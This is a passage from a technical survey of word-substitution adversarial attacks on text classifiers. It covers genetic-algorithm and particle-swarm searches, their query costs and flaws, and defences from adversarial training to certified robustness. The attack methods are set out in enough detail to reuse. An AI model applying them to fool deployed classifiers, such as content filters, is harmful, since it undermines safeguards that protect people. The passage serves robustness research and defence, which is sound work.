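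Adapted to text, this crossover would copy words from random parents until the child has four changes, then keep the original words. Always copying from left to right makes changes near the end of the text less likely to survive, and visiting the positions in random order would avoid that bias. Manzoni and colleagues tested both orders on problems from cryptography and coding theory. The crossovers that preserved the count generally did better than ordinary crossover with a penalty, but random order didn't help, and for two of their three methods it sometimes did worse. Those problems don't resemble sentences, so the results support preserving the count in general more than any particular order.

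Checking each child and trying again is simpler, and it works for any constraint that a program can test. TextAttack, the open-source library that Yoo and colleagues used to compare search methods, does this by default in its genetic algorithm. If a child fails the constraints, the program repeats the crossover up to 20 times and then uses a random parent. It queries the victim model only after a child has passed, so rejected children take computing time but use no queries. With a failure rate of 11% or even 36%, 21 failures in a row almost never happen. But if a constraint rejects nearly every mix, the program mostly copies parents, and crossover contributes little.

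Yoo and colleagues found that the original versions of the 2018 genetic attack and a later particle-swarm attack ignored the constraints during crossover. They added a constraint check so that all the methods would search the same space. TextAttack's reconstruction of the 2018 attack omits this check, so its crossover step accepts every child.

That attack also checks each replacement against the current altered text, not the original. As Jia and colleagues point out, changing one word can then allow or rule out changes to other words. No position therefore has a fixed list of allowed words, and two acceptable parents may produce an unacceptable child.

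### Inserted and deleted words

So far, the fifth word of one parent has always corresponded to the fifth word of the other. If the attack may also insert or delete words, this is no longer true. Suppose the original is "The food was cold", one parent inserts "really" and the other drops "the":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | The | food | was | really | cold |
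| Parent 2 | Food | was | cold | | |

A child that takes its second word from parent 1 and its first and third from parent 2 begins "Food food cold". Both parents are good English, so the error comes only from how crossover combined their words.

Researchers in evolutionary computing have dealt with this problem for decades. Harvey (1992) observed in *The SAGA Cross* that once candidates vary in length, a symbol's position usually no longer shows which feature it describes. He chose a crossover point in one parent at random, then found the point in the other that made the exchanged parts as similar as possible. *Homology and linkage in crossover for linear genomes of variable length* (Merlevede, Åhl and Troein, 2019) describes how a wrong pairing leaves the child with some parts duplicated and others missing, as in "Food food cold".

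The standard remedy is to align the parents before mixing them, as biologists do with DNA sequences. The program inserts gaps so that matching parts line up:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | The | food | was | really | cold |
| Parent 2 | – | food | was | – | cold |

Uniform crossover then chooses separately at each of the two gaps and deletes any gaps left in the child. The four possible results are all grammatical: "The food was really cold", "The food was cold", "Food was really cold" and "Food was cold".

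Moraglio, Poli and Seehuus, in *Geometric Crossover for Biological Sequences*, proved that this procedure has the same geometric property as ordinary crossover, with edit distance in place of Hamming distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. If the parents have lengths l₁ and l₂ and edit distance e, the child's length lies between (l₁ + l₂ − e)/2 and (l₁ + l₂ + e)/2. The two sentences about food have lengths 5 and 3 and edit distance 2, so their child has three to five words.

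The theorem limits how far a child can be from its parents, but it doesn't ensure that the child makes sense. Two parents may also have more than one best alignment. Moraglio and colleagues show that the letter strings "vint" and "writ" have three equally good alignments, whose children include "wvit" and "rit". Sentences that repeat common words such as "the" and "was" can have the same ambiguity.

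Alignment works better where a program can enforce a complete grammar, which does not exist for English. *Evolutionary Architecture Search Through Grammar-Based Sequence Alignment* (2025) applies alignment to neural network designs written as sequences of symbols under formal rules. The method aligns similar stretches of two designs and uses the alignment to guide crossover, so that a child inherits parts with comparable functions.

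Unlike a biologist, an attacker knows the single text from which all the candidates descend, so the program could label each word with its original position instead of guessing the alignment. Merlevede and colleagues mention earlier algorithms that attached labels to guide crossover. But labels don't settle how to handle words that were never in the original. If one parent inserts "really" before "cold" and the other inserts "slightly", a child might inherit both, producing "really slightly cold". TextAttack's genetic algorithm avoids the whole problem by accepting only changes that replace one word with another.

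## The first genetic attack on sentences, 2018

Alzantot and colleagues presented their attack on sentences in 2018 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Three of them had also developed GenAttack, and the new attack runs the same loop of fitness, selection, crossover and mutation. The two attacks differ most in mutation. GenAttack adds noise, while the new attack uses a routine named Perturb to replace one word with a close neighbour, chosen using a language model and the victim model.

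The attack is score-based. It only substitutes words, so all candidates have the same length and crossover needs no alignment.

### How Perturb replaces a word

Perturb starts from the original text or from one that the attack has already altered.

1. It picks a word at random, with probability proportional to the number of neighbours the word has within distance 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. Common articles and prepositions are exempt.
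2. It lists the word's eight nearest neighbours and drops any that are farther away than 0.5.
3. A language model scores how well each remaining neighbour fits in the word's place, and Perturb keeps the best four.
4. It tries each of the four in the text, queries the victim model, and returns the version with the highest score for the target label.

The attack measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between word vectors. Alzantot and colleagues also tried cosine distance and saw no noticeable improvement. The attacker uses its own word vectors, which don't have to match those inside the victim model.

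Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gives "The plot is boring and the jokes fall flat" a positive score of 0.20, and the attacker wants the output "positive". If "boring" has seven close neighbours and the other replaceable words have 13 between them, Perturb picks "boring" with probability 7/20, or 35%. Suppose the language model keeps four of the seven, and the victim model returns these scores:

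| Replacement for "boring" | Positive score |
|---|---|
| dull | 0.18 |
| dreary | 0.22 |
| tedious | 0.24 |
| tiresome | 0.31 |

Perturb inserts "tiresome", which raises the positive score from 0.20 to 0.31.

Perturb weights words by their number of neighbours, so it tends to pick words with several possible substitutes. But the number of neighbours has little to do with how strongly a word influences the victim model, and a word with no close neighbour never changes, however influential it is.

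The language model is a weak filter because it only ranks the substitutes. If all eight neighbours fit badly, Perturb still keeps four of them. If a word has four or fewer close neighbours, this step removes nothing. The language model was also slow, and Jia and colleagues note that the attack therefore gave it only one word of context on each side. In "The actor in this film was dull", Perturb could replace "actor" with "actors", because "The actors in" is good English and the verb "was", which no longer agrees, is outside the window.

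### Mutation as a small greedy search

A greedy search takes whichever available step most improves its score, without planning ahead. Perturb is a greedy search over the substitutes for one word. GenAttack's mutation, by contrast, makes a change without querying the model first.

Trying four substitutes and keeping the best helps much more often than choosing one at random. If each substitute were equally likely to raise or lower the target score, independently of the others, a random choice would raise it half the time, while the best of four would raise it with probability 1 − (1/2)^4, or 94%. Real substitutes for the same word aren't independent, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

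The published description doesn't cover the case where none of the four raises the score. OpenAttack, an open-source library with its own version of the attack, leaves the text unchanged in that case, while TextAttack tries another word.

Greedy choice also lowers the quality of the examples, because it favours substitutes that the filters should have removed. Suppose three of the four substitutes are true synonyms and the fourth makes the review more favourable. The fourth will probably raise the positive score most, and the higher score will be correct. Perturb will then choose that substitute, which makes the example invalid.

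### One generation

The attack creates its first population by calling Perturb 60 times on the original text. Perturb always returns the same best substitute for a given word in a given text, assuming the victim model gives the same scores each time. The first population therefore can't contain more distinct texts than the original has replaceable words. A nine-word sentence with five replaceable words yields at most five different candidates, repeated to fill the 60 places.

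After that, the loop differs from GenAttack's in several ways:

| Step | GenAttack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 6 | 60 |
| Fitness | log of target score minus log of best other score | target score |
| Chance of becoming a parent | softmax of fitness | proportional to fitness |
| Crossover | tends to take more values from the fitter parent | takes each word from either parent with equal probability |
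| Mutation | random noise | Perturb |
| Repair | clipping | none |

Scores are always positive, so the text attack can select parents with probability proportional to their scores. But this barely favours the better candidates once the attack is close to success. With two labels, a candidate scoring 0.45 is only 1.125 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.40. Under GenAttack's fitness and its default temperature of 0.3, it would be about twice as likely.

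Crossover can also undo changes. Where only one parent has replaced a word, the child inherits the original word half the time. The expected number of changed words in a child is the average of its parents' counts, and Perturb then adds at most one more. The search can therefore drop replacements that contribute nothing, provided it selects candidates without them.

### The cost in queries

Each call of Perturb costs up to four queries. The first population takes 60 × 4 = 240. In each later generation the best candidate survives unchanged and the attack makes 59 children, which takes 59 × 4 = 236. Over 20 generations, the limit is

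240 + 20 × 236 = 4,960 queries.

This assumes that the program stores each child's fitness score, which Perturb has already obtained by querying the version it returns. Scoring every population again, as the published pseudocode does, takes another 60 queries per generation, for a total of 6,160.

GenAttack used only five queries per generation, so its median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 160 generations. The text attack runs for at most 20 generations, each using 47 times as many queries. With blind mutation, which needs one query per child, the same 4,960 queries would be enough for about 83 generations. Alzantot and colleagues didn't test that alternative, so we can't tell from their results whether choosing each replacement carefully is a better use of queries than running more generations.

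Yoo and colleagues later measured how many queries the attack takes in practice, under somewhat different constraints. Successful attacks on BERT with counter-fitted substitutes averaged 78 queries on SNLI, 516 on MR and 5,098 on Yelp. The Yelp average can exceed 4,960 because TextAttack's version also queries each child between crossover and mutation, and makes further queries whenever the first word it tries brings no improvement.

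The language model uses no queries, but it takes time. Alzantot and colleagues reported that a successful attack took an average of 43.5 seconds on a film review and 5 seconds on an SNLI hypothesis, using one graphics processor. TextAttack's documentation for the attack includes a warning about the "very slow language model" and a recommendation to use a faster variant.

### Results in 2018

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews, limited to 100 words, and 500 SNLI items, all of which the victim models classified correctly. The IMDB model was the LSTM with 90% accuracy. The SNLI model had 83% accuracy and added up the word vectors of each sentence, so it ignored word order. On SNLI the attack had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

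As a baseline, they applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text, without a population or crossover.

| Attack | IMDB success rate | IMDB words changed | SNLI success rate | SNLI words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 97% | 14.7% | 70% | 23% |
| Repeated Perturb | 52% | 19% | – | – |

A 97% success rate would reduce the LSTM's accuracy from 90% to about 2.7%. The group counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 20% of the words on IMDB or 25% on SNLI. They expected a higher limit to raise the success rate but lower the average quality of the texts.

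Alzantot and colleagues took the gap between 97% and 52% as evidence for searching with a population. The comparison shows that the whole genetic attack beats one greedy run, but a greedy run that changes 20 words at four queries each uses about 80 queries, while the genetic attack may use nearly 5,000. Sixty separate greedy runs would have been a fairer baseline and would have isolated the contribution of crossover. When Yoo and colleagues later compared search methods within the same search space, beam search usually did better than the genetic attack.

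The genetic attack modifies a smaller share of words than repeated Perturb because it can select the candidates with the most useful replacements, and crossover can restore original words. Repeated Perturb picks words without regard to their influence and keeps every replacement, including those that barely help.

#### Why short texts are harder

In a nine-word SNLI hypothesis, the cap allows two changes. If five words are replaceable and each has four substitutes, there are 5 × 4 = 20 texts with one change and 10 × 16 = 160 with two. An attacker could try all 180 using a small fraction of the genetic attack's budget. If the attack fails on such a sentence, the most likely reason is that no permitted text fools the model, so a better search wouldn't help. In a 100-word review with 50 replaceable words and a cap of 20 changes, there are about 6 × 10^25 texts. These counts assume that each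 word's substitutes are fixed, which isn't true of the 2018 attack, but the difference between the two cases would still be large without that assumption.

Alzantot and colleagues report that repeated Perturb never succeeded on SNLI within the cap, so the table has no figures for it. This is surprising because replacing "runner" with "racer" was enough to fool the model in one of their own examples, and a single call of Perturb could find that change.

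In another published example, the attack used both permitted changes. The premise described a man and a woman standing in front of a Christmas tree, thinking. The hypothesis was "Two people talk loudly in front of a cactus", and the model labelled it a contradiction with 91% confidence. The attack changed "people" to "humans" and "talk" to "chitchat", after which the model output "entailment" with 51% confidence. The new sentence is odd English, but it still contradicts the premise, so the example is valid.

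Some attacks were easier because the model had low confidence in its original label. It labelled one of the published film reviews negative with only 50.53% confidence, and replacing "trite" with "petty" changed the label to positive with 63.04% confidence. This review belongs in the success rate because the model classified it correctly at first, but it is weaker evidence of the attack's effectiveness than a review the model had classified with high confidence.

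### The user study

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge the altered film reviews. The volunteers first labelled 100 adversarial examples as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original label. They then compared 100 altered reviews with the originals, giving an average rating of 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

The first result is good evidence that most of the altered reviews kept their sentiment. The paper's abstract says that 92.3% of the examples kept their label, but the figure is the share of responses that agreed with the original label. The 7.7% that disagreed could come from a few reviews that had clearly changed sentiment or from occasional disagreement about many reviews. The group did not report the same test on the unaltered reviews, so some of the disagreement may be about reviews that were ambiguous from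 the start.

The second result is weaker than the group's description of the difference as "small" suggests. The average rating of 2.23 is not far below 2.5, the midpoint between "very similar" and "very different", so volunteers evidently noticed the changes.

The study didn't test whether the texts were grammatical, as later evaluations did. It also left out SNLI, where validity is more doubtful because the right answer can depend on a single word. In one published SNLI example, the attack replaced "dress" with "skirt" and "cliff" with "ravine". The words in each pair are related but not synonymous, and with other premises either change could alter the correct label.

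### Retraining the victim model

Adversarial training had worked for images, so Alzantot and colleagues tried a simple version of it as a defence. They generated 1,000 adversarial examples from reviews in the IMDB training set, added them to the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all the added examples correctly, but on the test set it was no more robust than the old one.

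They concluded that the attack produces very diverse changes. That may be true, but the experiment was also a weak test of the defence. The adversarial examples made up only about 4% of the enlarged training set, and all came from attacks on the old model. The new model could learn those texts without becoming robust to other substitutions. Adversarial training on images typically generates new examples against the current model throughout training, which would have been very slow with an attack that took 43.5 seconds per review.

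Later defences did much better. In 2019, Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of every training text, which raised IMDB accuracy under a modified version of the genetic attack from below 10% to about 35%. Their main method computes an upper limit on the model's error over all allowed substitutions and trains the model to keep that limit low. Their best model trained this way was 75% accurate under the attack. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% after normal training.

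Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, tested several newer defences with OpenAttack's genetic attack. The victim model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each text in both directions:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.1% | 1.6% |
| ATFL | 85.1% | 75.5% |
| ASCC | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| S-GBT | 88.4% | 85.6% |

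ATFL and ASCC are forms of adversarial training that use gradients to find harmful changes quickly. S-GBT penalises the model during training if small changes to the word vectors can strongly affect its output, or if that sensitivity can change quickly. It generates no adversarial examples. Bouri and colleagues measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 reviews that the model had originally classified correctly, so the 1.6% accuracy for standard training means that the attack succeeded on 98.4% of them. An undefended LSTM is thus about as vulnerable as in 2018, but adversarial training has improved since that year's failed experiment. These defences target word substitution, and Bouri and colleagues leave attacks that delete words to future work.

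### The missing check after crossover

Crossover in the 2018 attack ignores the constraints. Only Perturb applies the distance limit and the language model, and only to the one word it inserts. A bad combination from crossover can therefore stay in the population for the rest of the attack, and it will have high fitness if it fools the victim model.

In one of the published film reviews, the attack changed "quite honestly" to "utterly frankly", which is not a common expression, although "quite frankly" is. Crossover could have produced the new phrase by taking one word from each parent, or Perturb could have made the two changes one after the other. The paper doesn't record which happened.

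The gap could only have raised the reported success rates. Alzantot and colleagues checked the number of changed words at the end, so a child that exceeded the cap couldn't count as a success. But they ran no final check to exclude texts with word combinations that the language model would have ranked too low. The 97% may include some of these texts, and the group didn't report how many.

In the repaired version that Yoo and colleagues used, the program copies a parent if the first crossover and all 20 retries fail. Perturb then changes the copy if it finds an improvement, so the new candidate can still differ from its parent.

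If each mix fails independently with probability f, all 21 attempts fail with probability f^21, which is about 11% for f = 0.9 and 81% for f = 0.99.

Retrying also slightly favours children with fewer changes. In the earlier example of two parents with three changes each and a cap of four, children average three changes, but those within the cap average 2.74.

TextAttack's reproduction of the 2018 attack omits this repair but, unlike the original, never replaces a word it has already replaced, which limits drift in meaning.

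OpenAttack's version also has no check after crossover, but a check is less necessary there because the attack looks up the substitutes for every word once, from the original text, and uses the same lists throughout.

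## Fixing each word's substitutes in advance

The 2018 attack checks each replacement against the already altered text, so a word can drift from its original meaning, and each change can affect which others are possible. Jia and colleagues removed both problems by choosing every word's set of substitutes from the original text before the search begins.

### Drift and order

Suppose an attack accepts any substitute within distance 0.5, and three words lie at these invented distances from each other:

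| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| simple, plain | 0.40 |
| plain, dull | 0.45 |
| simple, dull | 0.80 |

A review that praises "a simple story" can become "a plain story" in one generation and "a dull story" in a later one. Each new word is within the 0.5 limit of the word it replaces, but "dull" is 0.80 from "simple", and the praise has become a complaint. After k replacements at the same position, a word can be up to 0.5 × k from the original.

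The order of changes matters too. In "They made a choice", a language model may well reject "took" as a substitute for "made". But if the attack first changes "choice" to "decision", it can probably use "took", because "took a decision" is normal English. Crossing that text with one that still contains "choice" can produce "took a choice", which the language model would have rejected. Whether the attack can reach a given text therefore depends on the steps it takes, and the allowed texts are hard to list or count.

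### Three modifications

Jia and colleagues kept the 2018 attack's limit of eight close neighbours per word but made three modifications.

First, they computed each word's set of substitutes once, from the original text, and did not allow substitutes of substitutes. In the example, "simple" can become "plain" but never "dull".

Second, they used a faster language model that could take in six words on each side instead of one. A substitute passes if

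log P(window with the substitute) ≥ log P(original window) − 5,

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the words in the window. The substitute may thus make the window up to e^5 ≈ 148 times less probable. This is a lenient test, but it can reject all eight neighbours of a word, which a ranking that always keeps the best four can't do.

Third, they applied the language model only when testing a classifier. During training, they taught the classifier to handle every neighbour, including those the language model would exclude, to avoid specialising it to one language model.

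The attack also doesn't cap the number of changed words. With fixed substitute lists and no cap, crossing two allowed texts always gives another allowed text, so the attack doesn't need to check or repair texts after crossover.

Fixing each word's substitutes in advance gives the search space a definite size. Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10^31 possible altered versions per IMDB review and a maximum of 10^271. A review in which 65 words had two substitutes each would have 3^65 ≈ 10^31 versions.

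### Substitutes that don't fit one another

Because the language model tests each substitute only among the original words, substitutes that work individually can read badly together. One of the published reviews contained the phrase "a creepy guy", which the attack changed to "a terrifying buddy". "A terrifying guy" and "a creepy buddy" are both passable, but the combination is odd. In another review, "I can't wait till this comes out on DVD" became "I couldn't wait unless this comes out on DVD".

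Some errors come from a single substitute that is wrong by itself. "The three leads were all good actors" became "The three leads was all good actors" because the lenient threshold allowed "was" as a substitute for "were". A stricter threshold would remove more of these errors, but it still wouldn't test the substitutes together.

Jia and colleagues cited the 2018 user study as evidence that such substitutions preserve a review's label. But the reviews in that study had at most 20% of their words changed, so its result may not hold for an attack with no such limit.

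### From fixed sets to a guarantee

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, since a better search might have succeeded. Fixed substitution sets make a proof possible because they specify exactly which texts the classifier has to label correctly.

Take a very simple classifier that adds up one number per word and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. The text is "simple but charming story", the word "but" counts for nothing, and the other numbers are invented:

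| Original word | Allowed words and their numbers | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| simple | simple 0.2, plain −0.3 | −0.3 |
| charming | charming 1.0, delightful 1.2, pleasant 0.6 | 0.6 |
| story | story 0.1, tale 0.0 | 0.0 |

There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible texts. The lowest possible total is −0.3 + 0.6 + 0.0 = 0.3, which is above zero, so all 12 are positive. This check needs only seven numbers. For 65 words with three options each, it would need 195 numbers, while checking every text separately would mean scoring 10^31 texts.

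In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so the worst choice at each position can't be found separately. Interval bound propagation computes a safe estimate instead:

1. For each word, find the smallest and largest value of every coordinate among the vectors in its substitution set. These ranges form a box that contains all the allowed words.
2. Pass the ranges through the network layer by layer. If a lies between 1 and 3 and b between 0 and 2, then a − 2b lies between −3 and 3.
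3. Compare the ranges of the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, no allowed combination of substitutes can change the output.

The estimate is conservative because it ignores connections between values. If a and b are always equal and lie between 1 and 3, then a − b is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range of −2 to 2. A text that fails the test may therefore still be safe.

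For ordinary classifiers, the ranges become too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues made them useful through certified training, which minimises the classifier's ordinary error together with the worst-case error the ranges allow. They started with boxes of size zero and slowly enlarged them during training. They also trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors so each set fits tightly into its box. Without this layer, their IMDB model never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy, the share of texts it provably classifies correctly under every allowed substitution.

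The method needs a separate list of substitutes for each position, known in advance. In parallel work, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) showed in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* that it can also handle a limit of δ changes. They take each version of the text with a single change, multiply that change by δ, and use the region spanned by the resulting points. This region contains every text with up to δ changes. For example, when δ is 3, making three changes together is the same as averaging those three changes after each has been tripled. In their example, a short sentence had 2,951 versions with up to three typing errors, and computing the bounds took only two passes through the network.

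### Results in 2019

Jia and colleagues ran the genetic attack with a population of 60 for 40 generations, twice as many as in 2018. The IMDB figures below are for a convolutional network (CNN), which scans the text in short runs of words. The SNLI figures are for whichever of two models did better under attack.

| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
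|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 0.1% | 41% | 2.3% |
| With randomly altered copies | 35% | 0.3% | 71% | 1.4% |
| Certified training | 75% | 74.2% | 75% | 72.7% |

The true accuracy against the worst allowed substitutions lies between the two figures for each dataset. With certified training, the two figures for IMDB are less than one percentage point apart, so even a perfect search could have lowered accuracy by less than a point more than the genetic attack did. With altered copies, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35%.

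On SNLI, training on randomly altered copies gave 71% accuracy under attack, close to the 75% from certified training, but on IMDB it fell far short of certified training. This is probably because a nine-word SNLI hypothesis has far fewer altered versions than an IMDB review, so four random copies cover a larger share of them.

Against the certified CNN, the genetic attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Most of its successes were on texts the model was already unsure about. Before the attack, the model had over 70% confidence in the correct label in only 14% of these successes, compared with 92% for the normally trained model.

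Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. Training took two to four times as long as usual.

A certificate covers only the listed substitutes. Bouri and Saoud (2025) object in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that this gives no guarantee against an attacker who uses a different thesaurus. The lists can also skew training, because words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary have no substitutes and a model could be certified by relying on them. Jia and colleagues deleted all such words from the IMDB reviews to prevent this.

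### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy on IMDB has improved only slightly for small models. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, used the same kind of substitution sets, without a language-model filter. Their best design, a small recurrent network, averaged 83.7% accuracy on unaltered reviews and about 75% certified accuracy, compared with 81% and 74.2% in 2019. The main advance is a guarantee that can also cover extra text placed before the review. For 72.2% of reviews, the output provably stayed correct no matter how many copies of a neutral passage came before the review, even with substitutions in both.

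The bounds still prove nothing for normally trained models. Xie and Alanwar could say only that one such model's true accuracy under substitution lay between 0% and about 50%, with the upper figure coming from a greedy attack. In a test on 200 reviews, they then ran a genetic search on those where the greedy attack had failed, and it didn't fool the model on any of them. This suggests that with fixed substitution sets, a genetic algorithm doesn't necessarily find more successful attacks than a greedy one.

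Some papers report higher figures as "certified robust accuracy", but these aren't guarantees. Bouri and Saoud limit how strongly the output can respond to each input value, and report 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. The later comparison by Bouri and colleagues lists the same 84.3% and the same gap as accuracy under a particle-swarm attack. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true robustness, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

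The later comparison counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. This is why the CNN trained with S-GBT can score 83.0% under the genetic attack, higher than its 79.4% accuracy on unaltered reviews. Multiplying the two figures shows that it classifies about 66% of all reviews correctly under attack. The same calculation gives about 69% for the 2025 method and 62% for interval bound propagation, so S-GBT no longer leads the 2025 method on the CNN. It still leads on the bidirectional LSTM, with 76% against 70%.

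Interval bounds haven't scaled to large language models. For these models, researchers have turned to randomized smoothing, which queries the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. If one answer is common enough, one can show statistically that changing a few words won't overturn it. *CluCERT* (2025) applies this to sentiment, news topics and school mathematics problems, using 1,000 altered copies per text. The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it covers the combined answer rather than a single run of the model.

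### An attack that allows repeated replacement

In *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, Wang, Jin and He (2019) instead allowed a word to be replaced more than once. They argued that an attack limited to one replacement per word, or to the first few synonyms of the original, can get stuck with a poor combination of substitutes. Their improved genetic algorithm differs from the 2018 attack in three ways.

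- The first population has one candidate for each word in the text, made by replacing that word with whichever synonym most lowers the score of the correct label. The attack thus tries every word at least once, but an average IMDB review of 229 words gives 229 candidates instead of 60, which makes each generation more expensive.
- Crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other.
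- Mutation may replace a word that has already changed, using the synonyms of the current word, or may restore the original. Each position can change at most λ times.

Wang and colleagues chose the single cut because it is closer to biological crossover. It also suits language better because it usually keeps neighbouring words together, such as a noun and its verb or the two halves of an idiom. In a text of n words, the cut separates two neighbouring words with probability 1/n, which is 1% for a 100-word review. Uniform crossover takes them from different parents 50% of the time.

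The limit λ reduces drift but does not prevent it, because it applies to each step separately. If each step can move a word by up to 0.5, three steps can move it up to 1.5 from the original, and two steps are enough to turn "simple" into "dull".

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 200 correctly classified texts per dataset. Yahoo! Answers, one of the datasets, sorts questions into ten topics.

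| Dataset and model | Accuracy before attack | After 2018 attack | After improved attack | Words changed, 2018 attack | Words changed, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.7% | 7.1% | 0.9% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.3% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| AG News, LSTM | 91.8% | 43.8% | 40.0% | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 71.6% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 7.9% |

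The improved attack did better in every row, but some of the differences come from very few texts. On the IMDB LSTM, the 2018 attack failed on about six of the 200 reviews and the improved one on about two. The drop in the number of words changed is more substantial.

The experiment doesn't show which of the three changes helped, and the comparison may be uneven. Wang and colleagues describe the 2018 attack as never replacing the same word twice, while Jia and colleagues found that it could, so the baseline may have been a restricted version of that attack. The improved attack's mutation, as published, also has no language-model check, so it has more substitutes to choose from.

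Thirty-five volunteers labelled the IMDB reviews. They labelled 93.7% of the unaltered reviews correctly, and were slightly more accurate on the improved attack's texts than on the 2018 attack's. Some of the published examples are still doubtful. In one, "the worst film I have ever seen" became "the hardest film I have ever seen", and the model's prediction changed from "negative" with 97.2% confidence to "positive" with 99.8%. In another, "a warm and enjoyable experience" became "a lukewarm and agreeable experience", which is much weaker praise.

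The paper mainly proposes a defence that gives words with similar vectors the same code before they reach the classifier, so many substitutions have no effect. The defence raised the CNN's accuracy under the improved attack from 0.9% to 65.1%, but it offers no guarantee. The attack is still available in TextAttack with a default population of 20, which is too small to include one candidate for each word in most reviews.

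## Particle swarm search over sentences

The text attacks described so far keep the genetic loop and change how it alters words. Zang and colleagues replaced the loop with particle swarm optimisation, which Eberhart and Kennedy devised in 1995 for continuous spaces, and translated its rules into operations on sentences. They also introduced a new source of substitute words, which contributed more to the attack's success than the new search did.

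### The rule for continuous spaces

A swarm is a population of particles. Each particle has a position, which is a candidate solution, and a velocity, which is how far it will move next along each dimension. A particle keeps a record of the best position it has visited, and the swarm keeps a record of the best position that any particle has visited. In every round, each particle updates each dimension as follows:

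new velocity = ω × old velocity + c₁r₁ × (own best − position) + c₂r₂ × (swarm's best − position)

new position = position + new velocity

The inertia ω sets how much of the old motion continues. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and the random numbers r₁ and r₂ vary that strength.

Suppose a particle is at 2 with velocity 1, its own best position is 5 and the swarm's best is 8. With ω = 0.8, c₁r₁ = 0.5 and c₂r₂ = 0.25, the new velocity is 0.8 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.8, and the particle moves to 5.8. It has overshot its own best and may have reached a value that no particle had tried. Unlike a genetic algorithm, the method has no parents or selection, so every particle survives and keeps moving.

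### The rule for sentences

| Continuous search | Sentence search |
|---|---|
| Position | A sentence, with one dimension per word |
| Allowed values | The original word and its fixed list of substitutes |
| Velocity | A number for each word that sets its probability of change |
| Subtraction | A test of whether two words are the same |
| Adding the velocity | Copying words from a best sentence with that probability |

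The best sentence is the one with the highest score for the target label. The velocity rule becomes

new velocity = ω × old velocity + (1 − ω) × [I(own best, current) + I(swarm's best, current)],

where I is 1 if the two sentences have the same word at that position and −1 if they don't. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−v), then turns the velocity v into a probability between 0 and 1.

There is a problem with the sign. With ω = 0.8 and a starting velocity of 0, one update gives:

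| Current word | Velocity as printed | Probability of copying | Velocity with the sign reversed | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from both best sentences | −0.4 | 0.40 | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| Matches one of them | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Matches both | +0.4 | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

Copying does nothing in the last row, because the words are already the same. The printed rule therefore makes copying least likely where it would have the most effect. If a word keeps differing from both best sentences, its velocity approaches −2 over time and the probability of copying falls to 0.12. With the sign reversed, the probability rises to 0.88.

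This is almost certainly a misprint. Huang and Chen (2024) adapted the method in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* and printed the opposite sign. They explain that a word's velocity should rise when the word differs from both best sentences.

TextAttack's version also reverses the printed sign, using −3 for a match and +3 for a difference, but its search loop appears to undo the correction. The function that mixes two sentences starts from the first and copies words from the second with the computed probability. As a user pointed out on GitHub, the loop passes the best sentence first and the particle's current sentence second, so a high probability makes the particle keep its own word. For a word that differs from both best sentences, the first velocity is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the particle keeps its own word with probability 0.77 and otherwise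 takes the best sentence's word. The program therefore behaves like the printed rule, only more strongly.

The swapped order also affects what happens when no mix passes the constraints after 21 attempts. The function then returns its first sentence, which its comments describe as not moving, but the swap makes the particle a complete copy of the best sentence.

The search still works with either sign, because every copied word comes from a best sentence and a particle can't move away from both best sentences. The sign changes how quickly the swarm converges, so TextAttack's swarm search may do better or worse than it would under the intended rule.

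### The two-step move

A particle first moves toward its own best sentence with probability P₁. When it moves, it copies each word from that sentence with a probability set by the word's velocity. It then moves toward the swarm's best sentence with probability P₂, copying words in the same way. Over 20 rounds, P₁ and inertia both fall from 0.8 to 0.2, while P₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Particles therefore explore around their own best sentences early on and gather around the swarm's best sentence later.

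Each step crosses the particle with one of the best sentences found so far. At velocity 0, this is the same uniform crossover that the 2018 attack used. The main difference is that the partner is never an average member of the current population.

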